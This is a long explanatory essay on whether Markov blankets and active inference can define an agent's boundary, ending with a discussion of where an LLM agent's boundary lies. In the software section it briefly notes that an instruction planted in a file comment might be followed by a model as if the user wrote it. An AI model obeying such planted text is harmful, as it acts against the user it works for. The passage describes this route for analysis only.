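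The gaps also require influences to be fairly local. Palacios and colleagues point out that if every state acted on every other at any distance, nothing could separate an inside from an outside. Friston argued that where forces act only over short distances, whatever lies between two remote regions will form a blanket, and he concluded that blankets are "(almost) inevitable". To illustrate this, he simulated a "primordial soup" of simple units with short-range interactions and looked for a lifelike structure in it.

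### Free energy

Each history of the blanket determines a most likely internal history and a probability for each possible external history, so the internal history can be paired with those probabilities. For example, the height of the mercury in a thermometer corresponds to a range of likely room temperatures, so one could call the height the thermometer's "belief" about the room. The pairing works only if different blanket histories lead to different internal histories.

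According to the *free energy principle*, a system that keeps its boundary can be described as minimizing free energy, a bound on how improbable its sensory states are. Friston earlier argued that biological systems must do this because they would otherwise disperse into their surroundings. In 2013 he called that argument somewhat tautological and reversed it, arguing that any system that exists will *appear* to minimize free energy.

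The bound is the *variational free energy*. In a simplified form that leaves out the active states, it is

F = D[q(η) ‖ p(η | s)] − ln p(s)

- p is the *generative model*, a probabilistic model of how external states produce sensory ones.
- q(η) is the current belief about the outside, which the internal states encode.
- p(η | s) is the belief that Bayes' rule would give, according to the model, after the observation s.
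- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from that ideal belief. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise.
- −ln p(s) is the *surprise*, a technical term for how improbable the observation is according to the model.

Because D is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprise. *A tale of two densities* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, 2019) explains that this bound is useful because, to calculate the surprise directly, a system would have to consider every possible cause of what it observes, which is often intractable. The system can instead calculate F from its current belief and the model, by averaging ln q(η) − ln p(η, s) over q.

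*Active inference* treats perception and action as two ways of lowering F. Suppose a program steers a boat. Its model gives a storm a probability of 0.05 wherever the boat is, and its sensor is right 90% of the time. The model therefore gives a "storm" reading a probability of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14, and a "calm" reading 0.86. The sensor then reads "storm". The figures below are rounded.

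| Step | Sensor | Belief in a storm | Divergence | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reading arrives | storm | 5% | 0.23 | 1.97 | 2.19 |
| Perception: the program revises its belief | storm | 32% | 0 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Action: the boat reaches a harbour | calm | 32% | 1.03 | 0.15 | 1.18 |
| Perception: the program revises its belief again | calm | 0.6% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Perception can remove the divergence but cannot reduce the surprise, because it leaves the reading unchanged. To lower F further, the boat has to change the reading. Kirchhoff and colleagues therefore assign the divergence to perception and the surprise to action. This division is slightly too simple, since reaching the harbour also makes the old belief briefly out of date, which raises the divergence. Friston and colleagues also write F as complexity minus accuracy, where complexity is how far the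 belief has moved from the one held before the observation, and accuracy is how well the belief predicts the reading. Action lowers F by improving the accuracy.

The boat's low expectation of storms works as a preference. It may be a poor forecast for the open sea, but the program makes it come true by steering for harbour. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe a species that cannot swim and whose members sometimes drown. Natural selection leaves survivors with something like a prior belief that their kind is not found in water, and they keep away from riverbanks.

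To choose between actions in advance, a system needs a score for observations it has not yet made. This is the expected free energy introduced earlier, which Friston and colleagues break down as

expected free energy = expected surprise − expected information gain

A harbour scores well because calm readings are unsurprising, and a detour to look at the horizon may score well because of what the program would learn. In one simulation, Friston and colleagues removed the preferences so that only information gain counted. The simulated agent looked at a picture of a face one small patch at a time, with three hypotheses: the face was upright, upside down or rotated. It repeatedly moved its gaze to whichever patch it expected to reduce its uncertainty most. It grew more confident with successive eye movements and was less likely to return to patches it had just examined.

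That agent was built to work in this way, but the free energy principle also covers systems that nobody built. Friston and colleagues ask whether minimizing free energy explains what goes on inside a system or merely describes it. They answer that one can say only that the system *looks as if* it is making inferences, because outside observers see the blanket and never the interior. They also cite a theorem that, for any combination of behaviour and preferences, some prior beliefs make the behaviour optimal.

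This caution greatly weakens the link to agency. If some set of beliefs will fit whatever a system does, finding one is no better evidence of agency than being able to ascribe a goal to a broken thermostat. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) defends the principle against critics but agrees with them that it is fundamentally a method of modelling.

### Too many blankets, or too few

The surface of a rock is a Markov blanket too, and so is the container around a gas. Kirchhoff and colleagues discuss Huygens's clocks, two pendulum clocks hanging from the same movable beam. Each clock slightly moves the beam, which moves the other clock, and the pendulums come to swing in step. Clamping the beam would stop the synchronization. If you know the beam's motion, one clock gives no further information about the other, so the beam is a Markov blanket between them. Because each clock's motion carries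 information about the other's, Kirchhoff and colleagues say that the clocks infer each other in a very thin sense.

The objection is then short:

1. Anything with a Markov blanket engages in active inference.
2. Anything that engages in active inference is an agent.
3. Rocks and pendulums have Markov blankets.
4. So rocks and pendulums are agents.

Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion. Kirchhoff and colleagues nearly accept the second premise when they write that one can think of any system with a blanket as a rudimentary "agent", but they deny that a blanket makes a system autonomous.

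Other critics say that the definition picks out too few things, or doesn't pick out any one thing. Friston denied that a candle flame has a blanket, because gas streaming off its surface almost immediately destroys any pattern of interactions between molecules. But organisms also exchange matter with their surroundings, only more slowly. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) reports that flames and organisms both became candidate counterexamples because their boundaries move. It replies that earlier work had concentrated on static blankets, and allows the blanket to move with the thing. A comment on the post *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* also says that it is hard to choose the variables without knowing in advance where the agent will be at each moment. Moving blankets are a sensible repair for organisms, but they also seem to give the flame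 a blanket, and so to worsen the problem of too many blankets.

Critics also object that a single system has many blankets, though defenders regard this as a strength. In a simulation by Palacios and colleagues, cell-like units that each had a blanket assembled into a larger group with its own blanket, provided that the simulation gave them suitable prior beliefs about their neighbours. Kirchhoff and colleagues see the same nesting in life, from the parts of cells up to whole animals and even parts of the local environment. This may be good biology, but it means that the statistics don't identify which blanket belongs to the agent. Philosophers disagree even about which of a person's blankets marks the boundary of the mind.

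### Mere and adaptive active inference

Kirchhoff and colleagues respond to the pendulum example by distinguishing two kinds of active inference. The clocks engage in *mere active inference*, in which each comes to track the other. *Adaptive active inference* requires a generative model that covers the future, including what would follow from each action the system could take. An animal on a riverbank, for example, has to take account of a fall that has not happened and may never happen. An adaptive system compares its possible actions and takes the one with the lowest expected free energy, which lets it change its relation to its surroundings. If pendulums could jump from beam to beam, the adaptive ones would search for beams whose small movements carried information about other pendulums.

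This is a reasonable place to draw a line, and it resembles the enactivist requirement that an agent alter the conditions of its own interaction with the world. The argument for excluding the pendulums is weaker. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that the pendulums form a Markov chain, in which the future depends only on the present state, and that such a system is "enslaved" to the here and now. But an organism's memories are also part of its present state, as physical traces in its body. Given a complete description of that state, knowing the organism's past would presumably not help predict its future either. The organism must then differ from the pendulums in that its present state includes something that works as a model of possible futures.

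It is also unclear which systems pass. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that biological systems must have models with this temporal depth, but Friston and colleagues describe chemotaxis, such as a bacterium swimming towards sugar, as largely reflexive behaviour with a short horizon. If adaptive inference involves comparing possible futures, the bacterium probably fails, as the pendulum does. But if swimming towards sugar is enough, it is hard to exclude the thermostat.

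Kirchhoff and colleagues define adaptive active inference as the capacity to infer the results of future actions. MuZero, the game-playing program described earlier, meets this definition because it plans its moves, even though losing has no consequences for it. Kirchhoff and colleagues would probably disagree, since they also say that an autonomous system would cease to exist if it could not adapt. But their definition does not require that a system's survival depend on adapting.

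The distinction answers the objection by giving up the second premise. But a Markov blanket still can't serve as a test for agency, because the clock and the animal both have one.

### Particles that infer their own actions

Friston and colleagues respond in more detail. They call anything with the four-part division a *particle*, whatever its size, and sort particles into kinds:

- An *inert* particle has no active states. Their example is the interior of a black hole.
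- An *active* particle has some.
- A *conservative* particle is an active one whose own states undergo almost no random fluctuation. They suggest that all large objects may qualify, because small fluctuations average out.
- A *strange* particle is a conservative one whose active states do not directly influence its internal states.

Friston and colleagues locate something like agency in the last of these, the strange particle. Its internal states receive no direct signal of what its active states are doing, so its own actions become one more hidden cause of its sensations. The internal states therefore encode a belief about the outside and the actions together, q(η, a), instead of about the outside alone, q(η).

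In one simulation, an arm makes movements that look like handwriting. The internal states predict what the agent would see and feel if its finger were being pulled towards a series of points, and the active states apply forces to the joints until the sensations match the predictions. One of the internal states responds to down-strokes but not up-strokes, both when the agent writes and when it only watches the same movement.

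On this account, a fish appears to an observer to be hunting for food, but from the fish's point of view, the water carries it along and brings food to its mouth. The fish has beliefs about what will happen, and its active states make them true, but it does not know that it is causing this. Friston and colleagues attribute that knowledge only to other kinds of particle with deeper models. Inferring one's own actions therefore requires only a belief about movements that one in fact produces, whether or not one knows that one produces them.

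Friston and colleagues say that the distinction between inert and active particles "precludes any form of panpsychism", the view that mind is everywhere, because claims about inference concern only active particles. But by their own equations, a rock seems to be active. Its outermost layer can be treated as the sensory states, the layer beneath as the active states, and the core as the internal states. Outside air affects the inner layers only through the outermost layer, and the core affects the outermost layer and the air only through the middle layer. The equations forbid none of these influences, and a rock is certainly large enough for its fluctuations to average out.

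A rock is not strange, however, and the reason for excluding it seems good. In a strange particle, influences must run one way round a circuit, from the inside to the active states, out into the world, and back through the senses. A rock's core exchanges heat in both directions with the "active" layer above it, so that layer directly influences the inside.

The thermostat is harder to exclude. Its sensor affects its controller, which affects the heater. The heater affects the controller only indirectly, by warming the room and so changing the sensor's reading. If the device has little random noise, and the controller records the readings exactly, so that different readings leave different traces, it appears to meet the definition of a strange particle. Under the theory, the thermostat would then have beliefs about its own heating. Friston and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but they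 say that a thermostat can show a weak sort of "sentient behaviour", meaning behaviour based on inference, and that such behaviour can be so basic that it is trivial.

The thermostat and the fish then differ only in degree, in how many internal states they have and how far ahead their models reach. Friston and colleagues admit to being deliberately vague about how far ahead a model must reach. Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Physics to Sentience* that the foundations are vague too. The equations assume that the rules by which a system changes stay fixed over the "relevant" time, but Friston and colleagues do not say how much change would be significant or which periods are relevant. Since a rock erodes and a fish grows, the choice of period may affect which kind of particle something is, or whether it is a particle at all.

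The reply answers the rock example only because the definition of a strange particle restricts which states can influence which others. The formula for a Markov blanket does not specify a direction of influence. It stays the same if the inside and outside are swapped, and it applies to the barometer as well as the storm sensor.

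## When a statistical boundary is also a causal one

A causal boundary is a set of variables through which any intervention on one side must act to change the other side. This is a stronger condition than being a Markov blanket, and the storm example shows that a Markov blanket is not always a causal boundary.

### The storm example in reverse

In the original version, a storm has probability 0.5, a sensor reports the weather correctly with probability 0.9, and a machine copies the sensor with probability 0.8. Now turn the arrows round. The machine shows "storm" or "calm" at random with even odds, the sensor copies the machine with probability 0.8, and the weather follows the sensor with probability 0.9. (Perhaps the machine directs a fleet of cloud-seeding planes, in which case "sensor" has become a poor name for its control line.)

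The probability of a storm with both devices reading "storm" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36 in the original and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36 in reverse. The other seven combinations also match, because each version multiplies the same three numbers. The sensor is therefore a Markov blanket between the machine and the weather in both versions, and they could not be distinguished by any number of readings.

Forcing a variable to take a particular value does distinguish the arrangements. The table adds a third arrangement with the same probabilities, in which the sensor's state is random and drives both the weather and the machine.

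| Direction of influence | Chance the machine shows "storm" after someone forces a storm | Chance of a storm after someone forces the machine to show "storm" |
|---|---|---|
| Weather → sensor → machine | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| Machine → sensor → weather | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Sensor → weather and machine | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the original arrangement, the machine responds to the weather but doesn't affect it. In the reverse arrangement, the machine causes the weather. In the third, neither affects the other, as with a barometer's needle and a storm. Recording the order of events would help tell these arrangements apart, since effects don't come before their causes, but it wouldn't always be enough, because a barometer's needle drops before a storm without causing it.

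Active inference labels the states of a blanket as sensory or active, and applying these labels makes a causal claim. The middle variable is a sensory state of the machine in the original causal order and an active state in the reverse order, and the independence formula doesn't distinguish the two orders.

### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that writers on the free energy principle have confused two different ideas. A *Pearl blanket* is a feature of a scientist's model that simplifies calculations by showing which variables one can ignore. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a feature of the world, such as the edge of an organism. As an example of the confusion, they quote a paper in which Allen and Friston first write that a blanket can describe a system's boundary and then, a page later, that the boundary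 is the blanket, which a system has to conserve in order to exist.

Friston's "primordial soup" simulation shows how much finding a blanket depends on the modeller's choices. The simulated particles affect each other through both mechanical and electrochemical forces. To find the blanket, Friston mapped which particles affect each other electrochemically, took the eight most densely connected ones as the internal states, and traced their parents, children and children's other parents. The result looks like a cell with a membrane. But Bruineberg and colleagues point out that he gave no reason for leaving out the mechanical forces, and that someone has to pick the internal states before the procedure can return a boundary.

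Their best example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer makes neurons in the patient's spine fire, and the leg kicks. A motor command from the patient's brain can make the same neurons fire. If the motor command is the "inside", its Markov blanket must include the firing of the spinal neurons, which it causes, and the hammer, which also causes that firing. This makes the doctor's hammer part of the patient's boundary. Moving the boundary outwards leads to the same problem. If the spinal neurons are inside and the kick is the active state, a passer-by who shoves the leg becomes part of the blanket.

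From this they conclude that neither kind of blanket can settle on its own where an agent ends. Pearl blankets are sound mathematics but imply nothing about real boundaries. Friston blankets would imply a good deal about them, but only with extra premises about what the world is like, and those premises would then determine where the boundary lies.

The dilemma seems right about the mathematics, but the extra premises may not have to be "metaphysical", as Bruineberg and colleagues call them. For example, it is an ordinary claim that heating a room affects a thermostat's switch only through the sensor, and anyone with a heater can check it. Interventions also show that the hammer isn't a gateway between the patient's brain and anything else. In the simple network that Bruineberg and colleagues draw, striking the tendon doesn't affect the motor command, and the motor command doesn't move the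 hammer. The hammer is in the blanket only because it helps to explain why the neurons fired.

The paper drew more than thirty published commentaries. One reply is that a general theory of agents shouldn't be expected to identify a single boundary, and that needing further assumptions doesn't make the result arbitrary. This is a fair answer to part of the complaint. Bruineberg and colleagues emphasize that a blanket's location depends on how finely a model describes things (their own knee-jerk network leaves out the tendon). But a coarse model can be correct, because once the variables are chosen, experiments can determine which of them influence which.

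Another reply locates the problem in active inference itself. An observer who sees a light come on in a house can infer that someone is home, but a person who has just flipped the switch can't infer this from the light, because they know why it is on. An agent that plans has to tell the two cases apart, so it must treat its own actions as coming from outside the system it is learning about. Rats apparently make this distinction, since they respond differently to a light that signals food when their own lever press has turned it on. The commentary concludes that the Markov blankets that matter belong to an agent's model of itself and its surroundings.

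The criticism that active inference overlooks this distinction applies more to the bare free energy principle than to simulations like the T-maze, where the system's model specifies what each move leads to. Moving the Markov blanket into the agent's model may explain how the agent plans, but it doesn't locate the agent's physical boundary, as the commentary accepts.

### Influence without independence, and the reverse

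The objection so far has been that a blanket doesn't specify the direction of influence. Friston's equations do, since they list which states can affect which. But even the right pattern of influences doesn't guarantee that the state of a system at a single moment will have the blanket.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, noticed that papers on the principle had used two definitions of a blanket as if they were one. One definition concerns influence: the inside and the outside never act on each other directly. The other concerns probability: at any moment, they are independent given the state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues looked for systems that meet one definition and not the other, and four variables turned out to be enough. In the notation used earlier, with η for external, s for sensory, a for active and μ for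 internal states, one of their systems is:

dη/dt = −η − ⅔s − ⅔a + noise
ds/dt = −s − ⅔η − ⅔a + noise
da/dt = −a − ⅔s − ⅔μ + noise
dμ/dt = −μ − ⅔s − ⅔a + noise

Each variable drifts back towards zero while other variables and random noise disturb it. The last line contains no η and the first contains no μ, so the pattern of influence is the one Friston requires. Yet someone who knows the present values of s and a can still learn a little about μ from η. The probabilities that Biehl and colleagues give imply a remaining correlation of about 0.15. It remains because s influenced both η and μ a moment ago, and the present value of s is only an imperfect record of its value then.

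For the opposite case, they weakened the links from ⅔ to ½ and added direct links that bypass the blanket, each with a strength of about −0.08. They chose that value so that the correlation created by the direct links exactly cancels the correlation left over from the past. The inside and the outside are then independent given the blanket at any given moment, even though each acts directly on the other. This is the more damaging result for anyone looking for a causal boundary, because they would infer one from the statistics where none exists.

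Biehl and colleagues then challenged the inference from blankets to beliefs. Friston had argued in 2013 that the motion of the internal and active states can always be rewritten as a reduction of free energy, with the internal states encoding a belief about the outside. Biehl and colleagues gave counterexamples that satisfy both definitions of a blanket. They also showed that even where the rewriting works, the encoded belief can be arbitrarily far from the one Bayes' rule would give. Later papers avoid the counterexamples by attaching the belief to the *most likely* internal state for each state of the blanket. But the blanket determines that most likely state, so it is unclear why the belief should be attributed to the internal states. These problems affect the claim that a boundary is enough to make a system minimize expected free energy, but not programs that engineers build to do so,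 like the one in the T-maze.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, accepted that neither definition implies the other. They replied that the principle applies only to systems that meet both, which the early papers had not made explicit. They then worked out a general form for such systems. Its key restriction is that no *solenoidal flow* links the internal and active states with the external and sensory ones. Solenoidal flow is the part of a system's motion that circulates, like water going round a plughole, rather than settling. They found it unremarkable that beliefs can miss the Bayesian ideal, since inference can be approximate.

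The reply keeps the principle but applies it to fewer systems. A pattern of influence no longer guarantees a blanket, so researchers have to check each system for both the pattern and the blanket. Stricter versions of the restriction also make it hard to see what is sensory about the sensory states. Biehl and colleagues observe that if no circulation links any of the four kinds of state, the states form a chain in which the outside interacts directly only with the sensory states, these interact with the active states, and only the active states interact directly with the inside. The sensory states then no longer act directly on the inside. Friston and colleagues suggest that such chains may be common where forces have a short range, and give the example of a cell whose surface lies over its internal scaffolding, but the layers of a rock have the same arrangement.

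### How rare are such systems?

If the principle covers only systems that pass both checks, its scope depends on how many do. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied some of the simplest systems that could qualify. In these systems, every influence is proportional to its cause, variables influence each other weakly, and random noise acts on every variable. They reasoned that if the principle failed here, it was unlikely to do better in more complex systems.

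To a first approximation, weakly linked systems do have blankets. At the next level of precision, the dependence between inside and outside that remains is proportional to

(effect of s on η) × (effect of s on μ) + (effect of a on η) × (effect of a on μ)

The formula shows that the problem arises whenever the same part of the blanket influences both the inside and the outside, because both then carry the effects of its past. The terms vanish if influence runs in one direction around a loop, from the outside to the senses, the inside, the active states and back to the outside, roughly as in a thermostat. But as the links get stronger, the blanket generally fails in such a loop too, unless their strengths happen to match.

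The restriction on circulation is harder to meet. Aguilera and colleagues found that removing all circulation between the four kinds of state forces the links between them to be symmetrical, so the outside affects the senses exactly as much as the senses affect the outside. They think this is highly unusual for living things, which take in some things and expel others, and whose interactions with their surroundings are asymmetrical almost by definition. Barandiaran and colleagues made such asymmetry a condition of agency. If both papers are right, this version of the mathematics best fits the systems we have least reason to call agents.

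Aguilera and colleagues' last objection is that even where a blanket exists, the principle may reveal little about what the system does. The derivation concerns the *average* motion of all the histories that pass through a given blanket state, but the motion of one actual system depends on how it got there. They simulated six variables with random links of strength 0.1 and compared the actual course of the most likely external state with the course predicted from the average motion. The prediction drifted away from the actual course because it accumulated errors from fluctuations it didn't track, and it still drifted when they cut the noise to a hundredth of its former size. With weak links, the two agree only if there is no noise and the system observes its surroundings without affecting them, which makes this case a poor test of a theory of action.

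Defenders have replied that the claim in later papers was only about averages. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that organisms maximize their number of descendants on average. That may be true of a population, but it can't be used to predict what a particular organism will do next.

A better answer is to consider whole histories instead of single moments. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, agreed that Aguilera and colleagues' derivations are largely correct and that the older version of the principle is unsuitable for some simple systems. He conjectured that a version about whole paths would avoid the problem. Friston and colleagues' four equations, described earlier, give independence for whole histories. In Biehl and colleagues' first system, a complete record of s and a does separate the inside from the outside. In their leaky system,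 a complete record would reveal the leak, because the cancellation works only at single moments.

This brings the statistics much closer to causation if the record includes every variable that matters and the noise in each part is independent of the rest. Even then, independence doesn't establish the direction of causation.

*One person's modus ponens* makes a different argument in reply to another critique. It cites work finding that as systems gain more variables, the probability of a blanket between two parts of them approaches 1. These blankets are "soft", meaning they let some dependence through, and a "blanket index" measures how far each is from a perfect blanket. Approximate boundaries are surely the right thing to look for in nature, but weak statistical dependence across a boundary doesn't imply weak causal influence. The direct links in the system that Biehl and colleagues built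 don't appear in the snapshot statistics, so an index based on those statistics would put the dependence at zero.

### Agents that move

All of these systems have a fixed list of variables. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski reported Sam Eisenstat's objection that a Markov blanket cannot be drawn around a grasshopper, because the grasshopper moves.

Suppose a model's variables are physical conditions at particular places and times: what is happening on this leaf at noon, or on that stone a second later. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of such variables. If a grasshopper always followed the same path, one could draw a tube around that path through space and time. But the grasshopper jumps left or right depending on what it sees, so whether the variables at the stone belong to its inside, its blanket or its surroundings depends on which way it jumps. A tube wide enough for both jumps would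 include much of the surroundings, and a narrower one would sometimes miss the grasshopper altogether. Watching where it goes doesn't help, because a blanket is defined by the whole probability model, not by one outcome. The way out would be to start with variables that follow the grasshopper around, but choosing them requires identifying the agent first, so the blanket is no longer needed to identify it.

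In the discussion that followed, a commenter replied that a blanket need not consist of the model's basic variables. "The temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever it is" is also a valid variable, though its value depends on the basic ones in a complicated way, and one can ask whether a set of such variables separates inside from outside. Demski came to think that his argument had assumed too much by requiring blankets to fit neatly onto an underlying causal model. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a post that summarizes related work by Andrew Critch, notes that Demski no longer endorses the argument.

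He did raise a good question about what it means for one variable to be an input and another an output if the variables no longer correspond to parts of a causal model. One suggestion was to require that interventions match at both levels, so that "warm the grasshopper's skin" always corresponds to a definite set of physical changes. That seems workable, because an experimenter with a lamp can warm a grasshopper on the leaf or on the stone, and both count as the same intervention for this purpose.

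This resolves only part of the objection. The experimenter still has to know where the grasshopper is. A commenter on the *Formalizing «Boundaries»* post proposed describing it by properties such as its hunger and what it can smell, and the post's author asked how an AI system would locate those properties. Statistics and interventions don't obviously solve that problem. They are better at testing a proposed boundary than at finding one from nothing.

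### Defining boundaries and agents by causes

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* presents Critch's approach, which defines a boundary by the arrows missing from a causal diagram. The diagram follows a person, their boundary and their environment through time, with each affecting its own later state. Arrows also run in both directions between the environment and the boundary, and between the boundary and the person. For example, light reaches the eyes, which send signals to the brain, and when the person speaks, others hear the words. No arrow may run directly between the environment and the person. A direct arrow from the environment to the person would be *infiltration*, and one from the person to the environment would be *exfiltration*, as if someone could read the person's mind before they expressed anything.

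Real boundaries have some of both. Viruses get in, and the brain's electrical activity spreads faintly into the space around the head. Critch therefore measures the leak in terms of mutual information. In simplified form, infiltration is

I(inside next; outside now | inside now, boundary now)

or how much the present state of the outside reveals about the next state of the inside, to somebody who already knows the present inside and boundary. Including the present inside helps with the problem of shared traces from the past. The measure is still a statistic, however. If something missing from the model affected both sides at once, it could be positive with no infiltration going on. To be sure, one would have to disturb the outside and see.

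The post adds that people and bacteria work to keep the leak small. A bacterium takes things in through gates and channels, and a hole in its membrane is an injury. This work gives a causal boundary some connection to agency that the missing arrows alone don't provide, since they would also describe a sealed jar.

Kenton and others, whose causal definition came up earlier in connection with reference frames, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their definition doesn't start from a boundary. If a plumber swaps the hot and cold taps, a person in the shower soon turns the other one, because they were choosing the tap for its effect. A falling stone that breaks a window isn't an agent by this definition, because it would fall the same way if windows were unbreakable.

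This criterion resembles Butlin's view that an agent's outputs must result from learning what they lead to, but it concerns what a system would do rather than how it came to do it. It also requires more than prediction. If someone changes what a broken thermostat's setting does and the thermostat behaves as before, describing it as wanting 20° no longer fits.

### Three tests of causal force

These ideas suggest three experiments, which together ask more of a boundary than any Markov blanket does.

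1. *Does influence pass only through the boundary?* Hold the boundary fixed, disturb the outside, and see whether the inside changes. Then do the same from the inside.
2. *Do outputs change the outside?* Force the system's outputs to one value and then another, and compare what happens around it.
3. *Would the system adapt if those effects changed?* Alter what the outputs do, and see whether the system starts to produce different ones.

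In symbols, with do( ) for an intervention, the inward half of the test for leaks is

P(inside | do(boundary), do(outside)) = P(inside | do(boundary))

One can test a thermostat this way by keeping its sensor in a flask of water at a constant 20° while heating the room. If the switch does not change, the heat is not affecting it by a route that bypasses the sensor. The same procedure exposes the leak in the system that Biehl and colleagues constructed. With s and a held fixed, a sustained one-unit increase in η moves the average value of μ by about 0.08 in the opposite direction, even though the snapshot statistics showed μ and η to be independent given s and a. Few real boundaries will pass the test exactly, so in practice one has to specify how much leakage is tolerable.

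The machine in the original storm example has a sound boundary but fails on outputs, because nothing it displays alters the weather. The reversed machine changes the weather but takes no input from it. A rock both affects its surroundings and is affected by them, since its surface mediates the heat passing in each direction and a hot rock warms the air, so two-way influence should not be taken as enough for agency.

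The rock fails the adaptation test because it would go on giving off heat whatever effect the heat had. This test needs more care than the others, since a system has no reason to respond to every change in its effects. If someone wires a thermostat's switch to a lamp as well as the heater, the room still reaches the right temperature and the thermostat has no need to adjust. The tester therefore has to guess at the system's goal and make a change that bears on it. A single failure may mean only that the guess was wrong or that the system could not detect the change.

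The test's result also depends on how long the tester waits and what counts as the system. If a heater is replaced with a cooler, an ordinary thermostat will keep switching it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder, but the manufacturer would soon sell a version with the switch reversed. Something similar may hold for a bacterium. If its flagella began to push it the wrong way, the individual might well swim off and starve, while over many generations natural selection favoured descendants that responded differently. In both cases the larger system adapts to the changed effects, whether that is the thermostat together with its manufacturer or the lineage of bacteria, but the single device or cell does not. The same problem arises with a program that learned by reward and then stopped learning, since its training process would have adapted even if the finished program does not.

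## Where the boundary of a software system lies

A language agent has no skin or membrane, so anyone testing its boundary must first propose one. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a short program that averages a list of prices. The model requests an edit to one line and then a run of the program, which fails because the new line misspells "prices". The harness returns the error message, and the model's second edit corrects the spelling.

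It isn't obvious where the agent ends in this example, and the usual names are ambiguous. Milička notes that academic papers use "ChatGPT" for the model, for the model together with its interface, and for the character that users seem to be talking to. The table lists five candidate boundaries and shows how active inference would divide the system under each.

| Boundary around | Internal states | Sensory states | Active states |
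|---|---|---|---|
| A single pass through the network | The numbers computed along the way | The tokens in the context | The scores for the next token |
| The weights (the model's parameters) and the context window | The weights and the earlier text | The newest text from the tools | The newest text from the model |
| The model with its tools and memory | The weights, the context, the harness and saved notes | Results of commands and contents of opened files | Commands that change files or send data |
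| The computer hardware | Charges in the processors and memory chips | Signals arriving from the keyboard or network | Signals leaving for the screen or network |
| The user and the machine together | The user's thoughts, the agent's context and the messages between them | The user's senses and data from elsewhere | The user's other actions and anything the pair publishes |

The three tests of causal force ask whether influences cross only at the boundary, whether the system's outputs change its surroundings, and whether the system would produce different outputs if their effects changed. Software makes the first test unusually easy to run. An engineer can record everything that crosses a proposed boundary, play the recording back exactly while altering something outside, and check whether the inside changes. (The recording has to include the random draws of tokens.)

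### One pass, or a whole context

Of the five boundaries, the one around a single pass through the network is the tidiest, because outside changes hardly affect the pass except through its input tokens. If those tokens stay the same, rewriting the program's file doesn't change the numbers inside the network. The pass can also affect the outside, since forcing a different output token may change which line the harness edits. But the pass ends before the program has run. If edits stopped working, a later pass would receive different input and might produce different output, but this boundary makes the later pass a separate system, so the system it encloses cannot adapt.

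The weights and the context window together are a better candidate for the system. Suppose a tester secretly redirects every edit to a copy of the file, so the original keeps failing. The context then contains the correction followed by the same error message, and a capable model is likely to inspect the file and find it unchanged. The weights don't change, so this adaptation depends entirely on the context, and clearing the context would undo it.

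The difficulty is in saying which side of the boundary the context is on, because it holds the model's own edits beside the incoming error messages. *RefactorBench* (2025), a set of tests for code-editing agents, defines an agent's state as depending on accumulated actions and observations, and adds that the model need not have generated all of them. A token in an edit is active when the model outputs it, sensory when the next pass reads it, and something like a memory after that. Each way of classifying the context has a cost:

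- If the whole context is internal, the harness writes error messages straight into the inside, and nothing is left to serve as the sensory states.
- If the whole context is the blanket, only the fixed weights and the current pass are inside, which brings back the first boundary and its inability to adapt.
- If only the newest text is the blanket, as in the table, the earlier text is internal. This is the most natural reading, but it means that the harness can change the inside without going through the blanket.

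Harnesses do this routinely, because the window is finite. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the limit as

C ≥ S + M + T + H + R

where C is the size of the window, S the developer's instructions, M any retrieved memory, T the descriptions of the tools, H the history so far, and R the room reserved for the next output. With invented figures, a window of 200,000 tokens might hold 4,000 tokens of instructions, 6,000 of memory and 10,000 of tool descriptions, with 20,000 in reserve. That leaves 160,000 for the history. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the window is full after 160 steps, and something has to go.

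*LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) describes harnesses that hide old tool results by a fixed rule, or that move parts of the context into storage "beneath the agent". If the harness hides an early error message at step 161, the model may repeat the mistake, even though nothing new has arrived through its sensory states. Hiding the message is infiltration in Critch's sense, a direct influence of the outside on the inside.

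Someone with access to the context could also insert an edit that the model never made. The next pass would compute the same probabilities as if the model had made it, because the model has no other record of what it did. A comment in the program's file might also contain an instruction, which the model might follow as though the user had written it. Harnesses mark who wrote what, but the marks are tokens in the same stream. People can acquire false memories too, and drugs reach the brain without passing through the senses, so being open to this kind of interference doesn't rule out agency. But rewriting the context is part of how a language agent normally works.

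One response is to let the model control the rewriting. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* presents VISTA, a system that divides the context into labelled blocks, shows the model how recent each block is and how many tokens it uses, and provides tools for archiving and recovering blocks. It improved the performance of all four models tested, without extra training. When the model requests the removal of an old error message, the change starts inside the boundary and is no longer a leak. But the harness still has to carry out the request, which is a reason to put the harness inside the boundary too.

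### Tools, memory and hardware

Once the harness counts as part of the system, rewriting the context is an internal change. If an engineer plays back recorded command results while altering the real file, the agent carries on as before. Forcing the agent to issue a different command changes the file. The agent can also adapt over a longer period, for example by saving a note that its edits have been going to a copy. Of the five, the model with its tools and memory best fits the file-editing example.

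*MarkovSim* (2026), a harness for long scientific simulations, shows why the boundary has to include stored files too. It writes its progress to disk and rebuilds the context from those files at set points. If the boundary enclosed only the weights and context, every rebuild would count as interference from outside. Its designers intend each rebuilt context to hold the minimum information sufficient for the next piece of work. In effect, they are trying to make the agent's next steps depend on its past only through the context, although the agent can still fetch more from the files when it needs to.

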